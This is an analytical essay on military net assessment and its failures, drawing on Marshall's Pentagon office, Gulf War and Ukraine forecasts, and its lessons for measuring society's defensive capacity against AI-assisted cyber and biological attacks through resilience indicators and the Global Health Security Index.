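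Even a careful calculation of this kind tends to assume that both sides use their forces equally well. Marshall thought that error, bad doctrine and "stodgy planning" were more typical of real wars. He and a colleague, Joseph Loftus, had reconstructed how Soviet forces developed from 1945 to the early 1960s. Most Western explanations deduced Soviet weapons from Soviet military doctrine, but the history didn't fit. The Soviet Union began its atomic weapons and missile programs under Stalin, when published doctrine hardly changed, and its forces changed very little when officers began to debate doctrine openly in the mid-1950s. Marshall concluded that analysts needed to study the Soviet military as competing organizations, each trying to protect its own budget.

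### From a RAND paper to a Pentagon office

The US government had compared the two sides before. From 1953 a small group under President Eisenhower wrote yearly evaluations of how a nuclear war with the Soviet Union might go. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara had the group closed in the mid-1960s because he thought it duplicated other work. By 1971 President Nixon was dissatisfied with the intelligence he was getting on Soviet forces, and he set up a Net Assessment Group on the National Security Council staff, with Marshall in charge.

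The group had trouble getting started. It proposed a first study in August 1972, according to the papers in Kissinger's *Program for National Net Assessment* (1973). The secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, objected to running the study across several departments and to starting without a well-understood method. By March 1973 Marshall was ready to give up unless work began within a couple of months. Later that month Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, ordered a paper to define the process. According to Skypek, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral Thomas Moorer, then objected that civilians should not be assessing military matters.

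The effort survived largely because James Schlesinger, Marshall's friend and former RAND colleague, became secretary of defense. Marshall moved to the Pentagon as director of net assessment in October 1973. In *Casting Net Assessment*, a biography of Marshall's early career, Schutte (2015) argues that Marshall had formed most of his ideas about the method before he entered government. Marshall ran the office until 2015, and the Pentagon temporarily abolished it in 2025.

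### The four parts of an assessment

Skypek describes four parts of a net assessment: trends, doctrine, asymmetries and scenarios. He takes them from *Net Assessment* (1990) by Cohen, who had worked in Marshall's office. Each assessment covers a region, such as the Middle East, or a type of warfare, such as war at sea. Skypek explains the parts with two imaginary neighbors, Green and Orange.

To study trends, analysts collect figures on spending and weapons purchases over many years. Suppose Green buys combat aircraft for a decade but can't afford precision munitions for them. Its air force looks unremarkable. Then its economy grows, it buys the munitions, and soon it can hit targets that Orange cannot hit in return. An analyst who had followed both trends would have seen that Green was one purchase away from a large advantage. From these trends, analysts list possible shocks of this kind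 and judge which way the balance is moving.

Doctrine is how each side intends to use its forces, which Cohen calls its concepts of operation. Analysts study it to learn how a country would fight and what it might go to war over. For example, they would look for signs that Green's air force was shifting from defending its own territory to attacking Orange's. But published doctrine can mislead. Marshall noted that when a Soviet tank marshal argued against relying on missiles, Western readers took this as his personal view of modern war, though he was probably speaking for the tank forces.

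An asymmetry is an area where one side has an advantage over the other. Green is stronger in the air, while Orange is stronger on land and at sea, so the two would prepare for different wars. Planners often overlook such differences because they tend to copy their opponents. Marshall called this habit the symmetry syndrome. When the other side buys bombers, for example, planners buy more bombers rather than air defenses. He also saw it at a 1958 conference on preventing surprise attack, where Western delegates wanted to monitor missiles and long-range bombers and the Soviets wanted to monitor ground forces. The West could have offered to let each side monitor what it feared most, but nobody proposed this because negotiators expected both sides to accept identical terms.

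In the last part, analysts project the trends forward, often by 20 to 25 years, and test the resulting scenarios in war games. A Red team plays the opponent, a Blue team plays the analysts' own side, and a control team referees. The main purpose is to guard against mirror-imaging, the assumption that an opponent sees the world as the analyst does. But games have their own bias. In a RAND planning game, the players designed forces much more efficient than real ones and dropped obsolete weapons far faster than any real military did.

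### The naval balance in 1974

*Comments on the US/Soviet Navy Net Assessment* (Marshall, 1974), a declassified memo, applies these ideas to the balance between the two navies. Marshall was responding to an assessment that the US Navy had prepared. He thought its message was essentially correct but its measures were crude.

The Navy's charts showed trends in American strength relative to the Soviet Union's. Marshall accepted that the US Navy had declined in relative terms, but the charts didn't show how strong either side was, and a navy can decline relative to a rival for years and still be much stronger. He also questioned a statement that the Soviet Union could outbuild the United States. Between 1968 and 1972, a difficult period for the US Navy, the United States built 1,513,000 tons of warships and support ships, while the Soviet Union built 511,000 tons.

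Marshall complained that discussions of "sea control" rarely specified which seas the Navy needed to control, or why. He thought the Navy could not control the Barents Sea, off northern Russia, at the start of a war. In the assessment, the Navy also had to ship supplies to American troops in Europe so that they could fight for as long as the Soviets could. But intelligence suggested that the Soviets were planning for a war of only a few weeks. Airlift might matter more than shipping in a war that short, and Marshall asked whether anyone had studied how much cargo would get through even in a 90-day war.

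The most important asymmetry was that the two navies had different jobs. The United States had to keep sea lanes open and support forces overseas, while the Soviets had designed their fleet for the easier task of disrupting this. Marshall therefore doubted that an American navy equal to the Soviet one would be good enough. The Navy's charts hid such differences by comparing American aircraft carriers one for one with Soviet missile ships, and they left out submarines armed with torpedoes. On one chart, the arrival of a single new American missile, the Harpoon, reversed the balance. Marshall suggested instead plotting how many tons of ordnance each side could deliver at each distance. The curve for a missile ship would drop sharply at the missile's maximum range, while the curve for a carrier would slope down gradually, because its aircraft can fly farther with a smaller load.

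The choice of scenario mattered even more, because it changed which forces the Navy seemed to need, even when the two fleets stayed the same. Naval analysts often studied a "War at Sea", in which the fleets fought each other with no fighting on land. The US fleet won its battles but lost ships to submarines, which suggested spending more on anti-submarine forces. Marshall doubted that such a war could start, or stay at sea if it did. In the scenarios that people then considered plausible, such as a short war in Europe or a clash in the eastern Mediterranean, anti-submarine forces would be of little help, and the Navy would need more offensive forces. Major studies also tended to ignore allies and the other services, although Air Force fighters based in Iceland and Norway could intercept Soviet bombers before they reached the ships.

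Marshall said that the United States needed to find out where it stood, and that the evidence did not show that the Soviets had reached parity. He did not conclude that either navy was ahead, but his assessment removed the grounds for several confident claims, including the Navy's hope that the Harpoon would solve its problems.

### Habits that make the method work

In *Net Assessment*, a guide for military officers, Yale professor Bracken (2006) describes the method as a practice that people improve at by doing it. He compares the "net" in the name to the one in "net profit", and he warns that large organizations do not automatically bring their information about Red and Blue together. For example, RAND analysts in the 1950s overestimated the Soviet nuclear threat because they did not know that Soviet bombers had such unreliable engines that few could have reached the United States. A few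 intelligence officials knew this, but secrecy rules kept them from telling the analysts.

He also advises analysts to choose a time span deliberately. Officials tend to think in terms of the news cycle or the next change of administration, so they miss slow changes. China had almost no missiles facing Taiwan in the mid-1980s, but twenty years later it had more than 800. The increase averaged about 40 a year, which would rarely have seemed urgent in any one year.

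Like Marshall, Bracken wants analysts to study how organizations really behave. Soviet weapons design bureaus with political influence received more than their share of funding, so an analyst who assumed that every new weapon reflected a careful strategy would misread Soviet intentions.

Bracken thinks the worst gaps are often questions that nobody has tried to answer. In the 1970s the strategist Herman Kahn told a Pentagon audience that he and his colleagues were the world's experts on how to end a nuclear war. When an official challenged him, Kahn replied that he had assigned two junior people to the question for a couple of days, which was more thought than the whole Defense Department had given it. For such questions, Bracken prefers simple models and hard thinking about what they mean. He credits a two-hour study of fighter losses in 1940 with persuading the British government to evacuate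 its army from France instead of reinforcing it.

### Diagnosis without prescription

Marshall wanted net assessments to answer four questions, which Skypek quotes from a 1973 memo. Does the United States have a problem? How big is it? Is it getting better or worse? What are the underlying causes? Analysts leave the choice of remedy to policymakers, partly because it depends on goals and on how much risk a country will accept, and analysts have no special authority over either. Recommending a remedy would also give people who dislike it a motive to attack the analysis.

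The Carter administration's assessment of the US–Soviet competition shows the second problem. Its eleven task forces covered regions and topics, as Huntington (1977) describes in *PRM/NSC-10 Comprehensive Net Assessment Interim Report*. The assessment found rough equivalence in military capabilities and an American advantage in most other areas. Huntington's later memo, *SCC Meeting on PRM–10 Net Assessment, July 7, 1977* (1977), prepared the national security adviser for a meeting about the results. Huntington expected the State Department to grudgingly approve the assessment but completely reject the strategies attached to it. He was willing to send the assessment to the president without them.

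Even without the strategies, a reader could set priorities from the findings, because they sorted the unfavorable and mixed trends into four groups by what the United States could do about them. Planned improvements would halt the first group, and the second did not yet pose a serious challenge. The third could become troublesome within five years if the government did nothing, and the fourth was largely beyond American influence.

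In practice, analysts do not always stop at diagnosis. Marshall's naval memo made a loose recommendation, urging the Navy to look at whole families of weapons instead of relying on the Harpoon.

Net assessment is easily confused with threat assessment and systems analysis. A threat assessment describes what an opponent has and might do, without examining one's own forces. Systems analysis, which McNamara's Pentagon used heavily, compares ways of reaching a defined goal, for example to find the mix of weapons that performs best for a given budget. It works well when the goal is clear and the important factors can be quantified. In 1966 Marshall considered such studies the most sophisticated estimates of military power available, but he later judged them incomplete because they reduced complex problems to quantities. Dangerous-capability evaluations are closest to threat assessment, because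 they examine only the attacker's side.

### What carries over to AI

Marshall's central argument applies to AI with little change, because the harm a model can do depends on the defenses against it. His warning about symmetry also applies. A government that answers every AI-assisted attack with an AI-assisted defense may be repeating the planners' habit of matching bombers with bombers, when faster patching or a larger stock of protective masks would help more. Separated information is at least as bad a problem as it was at RAND, since AI developers do not have the defenders' records.

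Attackers who use AI are much harder to describe than a rival military. American analysts could study the Soviet military for decades and learn its habits, but these attackers are numerous and often unknown, and many have no written doctrine or budget to examine. Skypek limits his account to competition between states, though he notes that the scholar Yee-Kuang Heng has tried to adapt the method to terrorism and insurgency. Having more attackers also raises the odds that an attack succeeds, just as repeated attempts do. If 1,000 independent attackers each have a 0.1 percent chance of success, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Estimating how many people would try may therefore matter as much as estimating what each could do.

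AI assessors can test many of the models that attackers would use, often before release, whereas Marshall's generation had to infer the performance of Soviet bombers from incomplete intelligence. But AI assessors know less than Cold War analysts did about who will use the weapons they are assessing.

Another difference is that AI models change much faster than military forces. Marshall thought analysts could forecast an opponent's forces about four or five years ahead, because most of each year's budget went to programs already under way. Anthropic went from Claude Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1 in about five months, and a 20-year projection of what attackers could do with such models would be close to guesswork. But hospital budgets, public health laws and old computer systems change about as slowly as navies do, so Marshall's reasoning still applies to much of the defending side. An assessor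 could forecast the defenses over several years and test them against a range of possible models.

Blue is also no longer a single organization. Marshall worked for a secretary of defense with authority over all the armed services, yet Skypek notes that the services were not always willing to give a civilian office information that made them look weak. Software companies, DNA suppliers and local health departments have no common superior, and some compete with one another. AI developers belong to Blue but also make tools that Red uses. Anyone proposing a civilian office of net assessment has to explain how it would get information from all these organizations and who would act on its findings. A secretary of defense who accepted Marshall's diagnosis could propose moving money from anti-submarine forces to carriers, but no official has similar control over both an AI developer's safeguards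 and a hospital's software repairs.

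## How military net assessments have gone wrong

Analysts have badly misjudged some of the military balances they studied most closely, sometimes because they neglected the habits Marshall recommended and sometimes even though they followed them. Six types of error account for most of these misjudgments.

| Error | Case | A check that might have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Soviet bombers in the 1950s | Ask who holds relevant facts that the analysts have not seen |
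| Static count | NATO and the Warsaw Pact in the 1980s | Compare forces at the likely point of attack as well as in total |
| Misjudged skill | The 1991 Gulf War | Vary the assumed skill of each side and see how far the forecast moves |
| Misjudged will and organization | Russia and Ukraine in 2022 | Study the defender as closely as the attacker |
| Outdated reputation | Britain in Asia in 1941 | Check how old the evidence is |
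| Stacked worst cases | Defense planning in general | Give a central estimate beside the worst case |

### Missing information: Soviet bombers

RAND overestimated the Soviet nuclear threat in the 1950s because its analysts did not know that the Bison and Bear bombers had unreliable engines. In a hypothetical example, if the analysts credited the Soviets with 200 bombers and assumed that 90 percent would arrive, when the true figure was 10 percent, they would have prepared for 180 bombers instead of 20. Better modeling of targets, warning times and air defenses could not have corrected that ninefold error.

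Bracken traces the error to a division of labor. The military planned for American forces, civilian intelligence agencies studied Soviet ones, and each side guarded its information. Many people assumed the White House combined the two, but its staff mostly coordinated day-to-day business. Pentagon officials who read the RAND studies had no reason to suspect anything was missing, so they misjudged how much risk the United States was running. Bracken tells the story briefly and names no particular study, so his account is better evidence of how the error arose than of how large it was.

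Readers of the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had a similar problem, because that version left out some of the evidence on monitoring that METR's reviewers saw.

### Static counts: NATO and the Warsaw Pact

In the 1980s, Western planners wanted to know whether NATO could stop an invasion of West Germany without using nuclear weapons. Published tables showed the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, well ahead in divisions and tanks. The political scientists John Mearsheimer and Barry Posen argued in *International Security* that NATO still had a good chance of stopping an invasion. Soviet divisions were smaller than American ones, so analysts converted both sides' forces into a common unit, the armored division equivalent, which weights each weapon by its estimated value. The Pact's lead was considerably smaller by this measure.

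But a weighted total can still hide a local advantage. Suppose NATO has 30 of these units, with three in each of ten sectors along the front, and the Pact has 36. The overall ratio is 1.2 to 1, which looks close to parity. The Pact can put nine units in one sector and three in each of the others, which gives it a 3 to 1 advantage where it attacks and equality everywhere else. If NATO notices in time and moves three units into the threatened sector, the ratio there falls to 1.5 to 1. The outcome may therefore depend on how quickly NATO notices and moves, which the totals don't measure.

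The scholars in this debate understood the problem and argued about what would happen at the point of attack. Mearsheimer used the rule of thumb that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength to break through. He thought the Pact would struggle to reach that ratio in enough places, partly because only so many divisions fit into a narrow sector. Posen modeled the losses on each side, including the effects of aircraft and reserves. Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution rejected the three-to-one rule because attackers had often won with less. He proposed a model in which a defender can give up ground to save its forces.

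Eliot Cohen, whose account of net assessment Skypek follows, objected more broadly in 1988 that the optimists had left out much of what would decide a war, such as Soviet doctrine, surprise, and the difficulty of getting more than a dozen allied governments to mobilize in time. Skypek cites this critique as an example of how analysts go wrong when they rely too heavily on the size and structure of forces. Cohen's approach is harder to check, however, because a critic can recompute a ratio but has much less to go on when judging how long a government would hesitate.

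The war never happened, and the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, so nobody found out whether the optimists or the pessimists were right. The case is still evidence against treating the totals as an answer.

A country's average patching time can mislead in the same way, because attackers can look for the organizations that patch most slowly.

### Misjudged skill: the 1991 Gulf War

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States and its allies had to estimate how many casualties they would suffer driving the Iraqi army out. Iraq had one of the world's largest armies, with thousands of tanks and experience from eight years of war with Iran, and it had months to dig in. Public forecasts of American deaths ranged from about 500 to about 10,000. Epstein applied his model from the European debate and expected roughly 1,000 to 4,000. About 150 Americans actually died in battle. The whole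 coalition, a force of nearly 800,000, lost about 240 people in combat.

Stephen Biddle, a defense analyst who studied the ground fighting afterward, argued that better technology alone could not explain such low losses. Iraqi units had made basic mistakes, such as piling earth around their tanks, which gave little protection and made the positions easier to see. Such mistakes are especially deadly against modern weapons, so the gap in skill between the armies mattered much more than it would have with older ones. Other analysts give more credit to the five weeks of bombing before the ground attack, which destroyed equipment and drove many Iraqi soldiers to desert. Either way, the forecasters had expected the Iraqi army to fight much better than it did.

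A simple model shows how strongly a casualty forecast can depend on skill. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, proposed during the First World War that each side loses troops at a rate proportional to the number of enemy troops and to how effective each of them is. Suppose the attacker starts with A troops, the defender starts with B, and each attacking soldier is k times as effective as a defending one. If they fight until the defender has nobody left, then

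attackers who survive = √(A² − B²/k).

With 1,000 attackers, 800 defenders and equal effectiveness, the attackers lose 400 soldiers and 600 survive. If the attackers are ten times as effective, they lose about 33, and if they are fifty times as effective, about six. The number of troops is the same each time, so a careful count would not have helped a forecaster choose among these outcomes. The figures also assume that the fighting continues until no defenders are left, but real armies usually stop long before that. Forecasters can protect themselves to some extent by publishing a range, as Epstein did, but even the low end of his range was nearly seven times too high.

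Evaluators make the same error if they infer what a novice could do with an AI model from its test scores, since the novice also has to use the model well.

### Misjudged will and organization: Ukraine in 2022

American and British intelligence agencies correctly predicted that Russia would invade Ukraine in February 2022. Forecasts of the fighting were much less accurate. *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine* (Renz, 2023) recounts that some American intelligence officials reportedly expected Kyiv to fall within days and the war to end after a few weeks. Instead, poorly organized and badly equipped Russian troops failed to take the capital and suffered heavy losses.

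Cohen returned to failed assessments in *The Russia-Ukraine War* (2024), written with the historian Phillips O'Brien. They argue that the misjudgment of the war was more than an ordinary mistake, because leading experts had been so far wrong and so certain. According to *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024), a review by the political scientist Peter Rutland in The National Interest, they based this conclusion on 181 publications from think tanks, newspapers and magazines, and on three workshops with some of the experts.

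They found that most of the analysis came from just 10 to 20 people at think tanks in Washington. These experts had studied the Russian military, but none had done serious research on Ukraine's, even though Ukraine had been at war since 2014. Much of their attention had gone to a possible Russian attack on the Baltic states, which RAND researchers expected in a 2017 study to succeed within 36 to 60 hours. For Ukraine they looked at force ratios, which favored Russia by ten to one in aircraft and four to one in tanks. They also accepted much of the Russian military's view of itself as a reformed, professional force with valuable experience from Chechnya, Georgia and Syria. Many expected something like the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, in which heavy air attacks and fast-moving ground forces overwhelmed the defenders.

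Marshall would hardly have called this net assessment, because the analysts had studied Red closely but Blue very little, and had used a static count in place of the missing analysis.

Specialists on the Russian military have disputed much of this criticism, which Cohen and O'Brien first made in articles in 2022. Renz denies that experts generally expected a quick Russian victory. She blames policymakers and pundits, who had neglected Russia for years and then overcorrected. In January 2014 the NATO Defense College held a conference called "Does Russia Matter?" and concluded that Russia mattered much less than it once had. Russia seized Crimea soon afterward. By June a retired general was telling a British parliamentary committee that Russia was years ahead of the West in its ability to mount large conventional operations.

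Some specialists warned against this swing at the time. Dmitry Gorenburg, an American analyst, wrote in 2014 that the operation in Crimea, where Ukraine had not resisted, revealed nothing about how Russian forces would perform in a complex war. Tor Bukkvoll, a Norwegian analyst, wrote in 2016 that overestimating Russia had become the greater danger. According to Renz, decision-makers ignored such warnings because they did not fit the prevailing view.

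Renz may disagree with Cohen and O'Brien partly because they looked at different people. Renz defines experts as researchers with language skills and a long record of work on the Russian military, while Cohen and O'Brien sampled what think tanks and the press published. There could have been a fair number of cautious specialists while journalists kept returning to a few confident ones. Part of the problem would then resemble the bomber case, because useful knowledge existed but did not reach decision-makers. That would still not explain why so few Western researchers had studied the Ukrainian army. Renz attributes this to long-standing priorities in scholarship and foreign policy rather than to any failure by the Russia specialists.

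Other replies concern how much anyone could have known. War on the Rocks' *Strange Debacle* (2022), a response to an early article by O'Brien, points to falsified reports inside the Russian armed forces. It also notes that the invasion plan broke with Russia's doctrine, exercises and past operations, and lacked a single commander. An analyst who understood Russian doctrine perfectly would therefore have expected a better-run attack. Renz adds that morale, corruption and leadership can change quickly and have different effects in different wars. These factors are also hard to measure in civilian defenses. For example, several countries that had scored well on the Global Health Security Index, a ranking of readiness for epidemics, fared badly against COVID-19.

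These replies are a better excuse for the wrong prediction than for the confidence behind it. If nobody can measure morale or leadership well, forecasts that depend on them should have wide margins of error. The experience doesn't seem to have made experts much more cautious. When *Foreign Affairs* asked 73 of them in January 2023 whether Ukraine would eventually have to give up territory, 44 rated their confidence in their answer at seven or more out of ten, and only 15 at four or less.

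The misjudgment may also have affected the war. Cohen and O'Brien argue that pessimism about Ukraine's chances held back Western military aid, since sending weapons to a country expected to collapse seemed pointless. Renz thinks this is hard to verify, and Rutland mentions other motives for limiting aid, including a fear that Russia would capture the weapons. Rutland also warns against writing Russia off. In October 2024 Russia still held 18 percent of Ukraine, and he thought historians would call the war a Russian victory if it ended then. So the force ratios may have been a better guide to a long war than to the first weeks.

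A developer repeats the military analysts' mistake of examining only one side when it measures a model's offensive skill in detail but does not study the organizations that attackers would target.

### Old reputations and stacked worst cases

Analysts overestimated the opponent in the bomber, Gulf War and Ukraine cases, but they can also underestimate one. In October 1941 the journalist John Gunther wrote that Britain was, "as everyone knows", the strongest military power in Asia. He had interviewed leaders in six countries that summer, including Japan, China and the United States. Bracken points out that the statement had been true for nearly a century. Within a few months Japan had shown that Britain was a distant third, behind Japan and the United States. Gunther had accurately reported what well-informed people believed, but their beliefs were out of date. Judgments about what AI models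 cannot do also go out of date, and much faster.

Overestimates have a more persistent cause. Renz argues that assessments of an opponent are always part of a wider debate about defense planning, in which people want money for particular programs. Worst-case estimates are common in these debates, and participants tend to ignore evidence against them. Officials may never have to answer for exaggerating a threat, but they will certainly have to answer for underestimating an attack.

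Small, honest margins of caution can compound into a large exaggeration. Suppose a threat estimate is the product of five factors, each estimated by a different specialist. If each specialist adds 20 percent to be safe, the result is about two and a half times as large as their true beliefs imply. An assessor who picks the pessimistic figure at every step of an AI-assisted attack chain inflates the result in the same way.

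Planning against the worst case is reasonable when being unprepared would be disastrous, but it causes problems when readers mistake the worst case for the most likely one. The overestimate of Russia's military shows that a worst-case estimate isn't always cautious in its effects. It supported stronger defenses for NATO members, but it also made helping Ukraine look futile.

### Secrecy in the Office of Net Assessment

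Cohen and O'Brien could study the Ukraine forecasts because the forecasters had published them. Outsiders can't check the work of Marshall's old Pentagon office, the Office of Net Assessment, in the same way. Many of its studies were highly classified, and some "went to only one or two consumers", according to Cohen, as quoted by The New York Times (2025). An unsigned blog post, *What is Net Assessment?* (2016), says that only one of 25 net assessments from Marshall's career is public. But it also says he was director for 65 years, when he served about 41, so its count may be wrong too.

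Secrecy has a purpose, because an honest net assessment lists a country's own weaknesses. But it also prevents people with relevant knowledge from correcting mistakes, and makes even basic facts about the Defense Department's Office of Net Assessment hard to establish. Charles Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, said in a Senate speech (*Office of Net Assessment*, 2022) that by the director's own account in 2018, the office had not produced a net assessment since 2007. The department's inspector general wrote that the office did produce highly classified ones. The director and the inspector general may have meant different things by the term, but a reader without a security clearance cannot tell. In 2020 Grassley asked for a list of the office's contracts over the previous five years. He complained in a later letter that the office supplied a list but classified all of it.

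Defenders of the office point to its early attention to China. Bracken says that several of its studies in the 1980s identified Asia as a likely area of military competition, when few people saw an immediate problem there beyond Korea. Andrew Krepinevich, who once worked in the office, says in a commentary carried by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, that the office's analysts anticipated China's military challenge by several decades, with a staff of about a dozen and a research budget of roughly $20 million.

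This was a valuable warning if it happened as they describe. But an office that issued 100 long-range warnings, each with a one in ten chance of coming true, would be right about ten times. Without a record of the other 90, nobody could tell whether the office was perceptive or had just made a lot of predictions. Much of the public account also comes from people who worked in the office or closely with it.

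### Disputed contracts and closure

The office bought much of its research from outside contractors. DoD OIG's *Research Project on DoD Office of Net Assessment Contract Management* (2019), a memo from the department's inspector general, reviews four contracts with Professor Stefan Halper, worth $1.05 million in total, for studies of China, Russia and India. Grassley had asked for the review after allegations that the office's contracts supported partisan or wasteful activities. Halper delivered nearly all the work on time and within the agreed price.

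The office could not show, though, that Halper had done the interviews and some of the travel he had proposed. For one study, he had proposed interviewing a former Russian deputy foreign minister, among others. Across the four contracts, only 12 of 2,255 footnotes cited an interview by Halper. Staff told the inspector general that they cared more about the information in a study than about whom the contractor had met, and that they treated other contractors the same way. That attitude weakens the assessments as well as the bookkeeping, because a claim about China's intentions deserves more weight if it comes from a former official than from a newspaper, and the office did not check which kind of source it was getting.

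A later, wider review, DoD OIG's *Audit of the Office of Net Assessment's Contract Administration Procedures* (2022), found that staff had inappropriately approved $9.8 million in invoices. The office shared responsibility with a separate Pentagon department that awarded its contracts. The audit also found poor oversight and record-keeping, and warned that the office might not have received all the services it paid for. Grassley went further in his speech, calling the office a "slush fund".

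On March 13, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth abolished the Office of Net Assessment. He ordered the department to reassign the staff and end the contracts, but also asked for a plan, due within 30 days, to rebuild the office around his priorities (Breaking Defense, *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*). Senator Jack Reed, a Democrat, called the decision shortsighted, while Grassley welcomed it (Lubin 2025, *Pete Hegseth shutters Pentagon office that helped military leaders plan*). The Pentagon spoke of pressing security challenges, accountability and efficiency, and did not cite any mistaken assessment.

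Hegseth restored the office in October 2025, with a smaller budget and a lower rank. In August 2026, a Department of Defense (2026) list of officials still described the office as disestablished and named no director after March 2025. The office had always depended on the secretary of defense for its existence, and because so few people could read its work, it had little chance of winning supporters elsewhere.

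### Wrong estimates and missing ones

The usual defense of net assessment is that having no estimate is often worse than having a wrong one. Bracken calls a wrong estimate a failure of method and a missing one a failure of imagination. In his business example, General Motors in the 1970s watched Ford and Chrysler closely and missed the competition from Toyota and Nissan. Without an estimate, officials tend to make a series of small decisions that each seem reasonable at the time, which is how Bracken describes British policy toward Hitler in the 1930s.

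How accurate an assessment must be to help depends on the decision. Suppose a government can pay 10 for a defense against a threat that has a 30 percent chance of being real. If the threat is real and the government has no defense, it loses 30. With no assessment, its cheapest policy is to do without the defense, at an average cost of 9. Now suppose it follows an assessment that is right 70 percent of the time, whether or not the threat is real. It buys the defense in 42 percent of cases, at an average cost of 4.2, and faces a real threat without a defense in 9 percent, at an average cost of 2.7. The total is 6.9, nearly a quarter less than with no assessment. If the assessment is right less than about 54 percent of the time, the government would do better to ignore it.

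The Ukraine forecasts may have done harm if they discouraged governments from sending weapons that would have helped. But those governments had to decide anyway, and without published forecasts they would have relied on private guesses about the same two armies. Publishing the forecasts let Cohen and O'Brien discover that nobody had seriously studied the Ukrainian side.

Better methods will probably not prevent the next surprise. Renz quotes Richard Betts, a scholar of intelligence failures, who warned in 1978 that faith in perfect procedures is an illusion and becomes dangerous when it leads to overconfidence. An assessor can still write down the assumptions, give a range of estimates and say what evidence would change the conclusion. A developer who releases an AI model without assessing society's defenses also relies on assumptions about those defenses, but gives nobody a chance to find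 the errors.

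## How a society's defensive capacity can be measured

An assessor can measure a society's defenses by observing them in an exercise, a test or a real emergency, or by collecting indicators. Indicators are facts that usually go along with a good defense, such as the number of hospital beds or the existence of an emergency plan. They are cheap to collect and can cover whole countries, but they can miss how well a defense works in an emergency.

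### What resilience means

Resilience, one part of defensive capacity, is the ability to absorb a shock, recover from it and adapt. The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts resilience measures by these functions. In a cyberattack on a hospital, separate networks would help it absorb the attack by making it harder for an infection in the billing office to spread to intensive care. Offline backups would help it recover without paying a ransom, and reporting the incident would help it and other hospitals adapt. The report also includes measures that resist a shock, such as a second proof of identity at login, though these are closer to prevention.

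Earthquake engineers often measure resilience by the total function a system loses until it recovers. Suppose one hospital loses 80 percent of its function and recovers at a steady rate over five days. Its total loss is half of 80 percent times five days, which equals two days of complete closure. A second hospital initially loses only 30 percent but recovers steadily over 30 days, so its total loss is greater, equal to four and a half days of complete closure.

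Recovery also depends on other organizations. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports resumed operations fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline employees from getting to work.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience may also affect which countries gain most from AI, because accidents and misuse offset some of the benefits. A country that adopts advanced AI later but handles incidents well could therefore end up ahead of one that adopted it first.

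### The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) adapts the indicator method to risks from AI. An analyst defines qualities that nobody can observe directly, then chooses measurable facts to stand in for them. The framework has three such qualities. Vulnerability means the background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm. Coping capacity means the resources for responding and recovering immediately after a shock. Adaptive capacity means the policies and other measures that reduce the risk over the medium and long term.

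| Category | Examples for cyberattacks | Examples for chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Share of people online; share of businesses that have had incidents | Hospital beds per person; population density; presence of extremist groups |
| Coping capacity | How widely organizations install patches; number of security professionals | Stockpiles of medicines; specialist training for first responders |
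| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists; standards for critical infrastructure | Screening of DNA orders; long-term emergency planning |

A developer could use the results to set stricter safeguards where defenses are weak, and a government could use them to decide which defenses to strengthen.

Some of the indicators only loosely track what they are meant to measure. Gandhi and colleagues suggest estimating the number of security professionals by counting users of GitHub, a website where programmers share code, but many programmers know little about security. The categories also overlap. For example, the number of hospital beds affects both how vulnerable a country is and how well it copes. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society made no meaningful response, which would have separated the two, but they thought this definition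 would be too difficult to apply.

### The trial on Australia

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia with public data. Biological risks were easier to cover because the Global Health Security Index publishes the detailed scores behind its totals, while they found no cybersecurity index with equally useful detail. Their list of indicators includes patch adoption, but their results for Australia have no figure for it, so an assessor could not use those results to compare how fast attackers and defenders move.

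Some of the evidence was thin. The figure for recent chemical and biological training in hospitals came from a survey of six Queensland hospitals, two of which had run such training in the previous year. The B-minus grade for Australia's plan for responding to chemical and biological incidents, measured against a NATO standard, apparently came from the AI model Claude.

Other figures were more reliable but hard to interpret. About 30.5 percent of Australian businesses with ten or more employees had experienced cyber incidents, compared with an average of 19.5 percent across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Australian businesses might suffer more attacks or be better at noticing them.

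The biggest problem was the lack of a baseline. Australia had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an OECD average of 4.6, but nobody had worked out how many beds an AI-assisted attack would require. Australia's number might be enough, or even the OECD average might be too low. Rankings don't solve this, because they only compare countries with each other. Australia ranked second in the world on the index's measure of oversight for research that people could misuse, yet it scored only 50 percent and had no requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

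Gandhi and colleagues therefore did not attempt an overall score. They concluded that Australia might have room to improve in areas such as medical stockpiles, DNA screening and government cybersecurity. An assessor would have to specify the attack a defense must withstand before calling it adequate.

### The Global Health Security Index before the pandemic

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index in October 2019, about two months before doctors in Wuhan identified the first cases of COVID-19. The index assessed 195 countries using 140 questions in six categories, as *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic* describes. Five categories cover areas such as detecting outbreaks and treating patients. The sixth, called the risk environment, covers broader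 conditions such as government effectiveness and public trust. Each country's score, from 0 to 100, is a weighted average of the categories. The average score was 40.2, and NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) reported that no country was fully prepared.

The 2019 Global Health Security Index, which rated countries' preparedness for epidemics, ranked the United States first with a score of 83.5 out of 100 and the United Kingdom second. By the summer of 2020, both had among the highest reported COVID-19 death rates in the world.

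*The U.S. and COVID-19*, the GHS Index's response early in the pandemic, said that the United States' top score had never meant the country was adequately prepared, and that "capacity alone is insufficient if that capacity isn't fully leveraged". It also pointed to weaknesses in the detailed results, where the country ranked 175th on access to healthcare and scored zero on public confidence in government.

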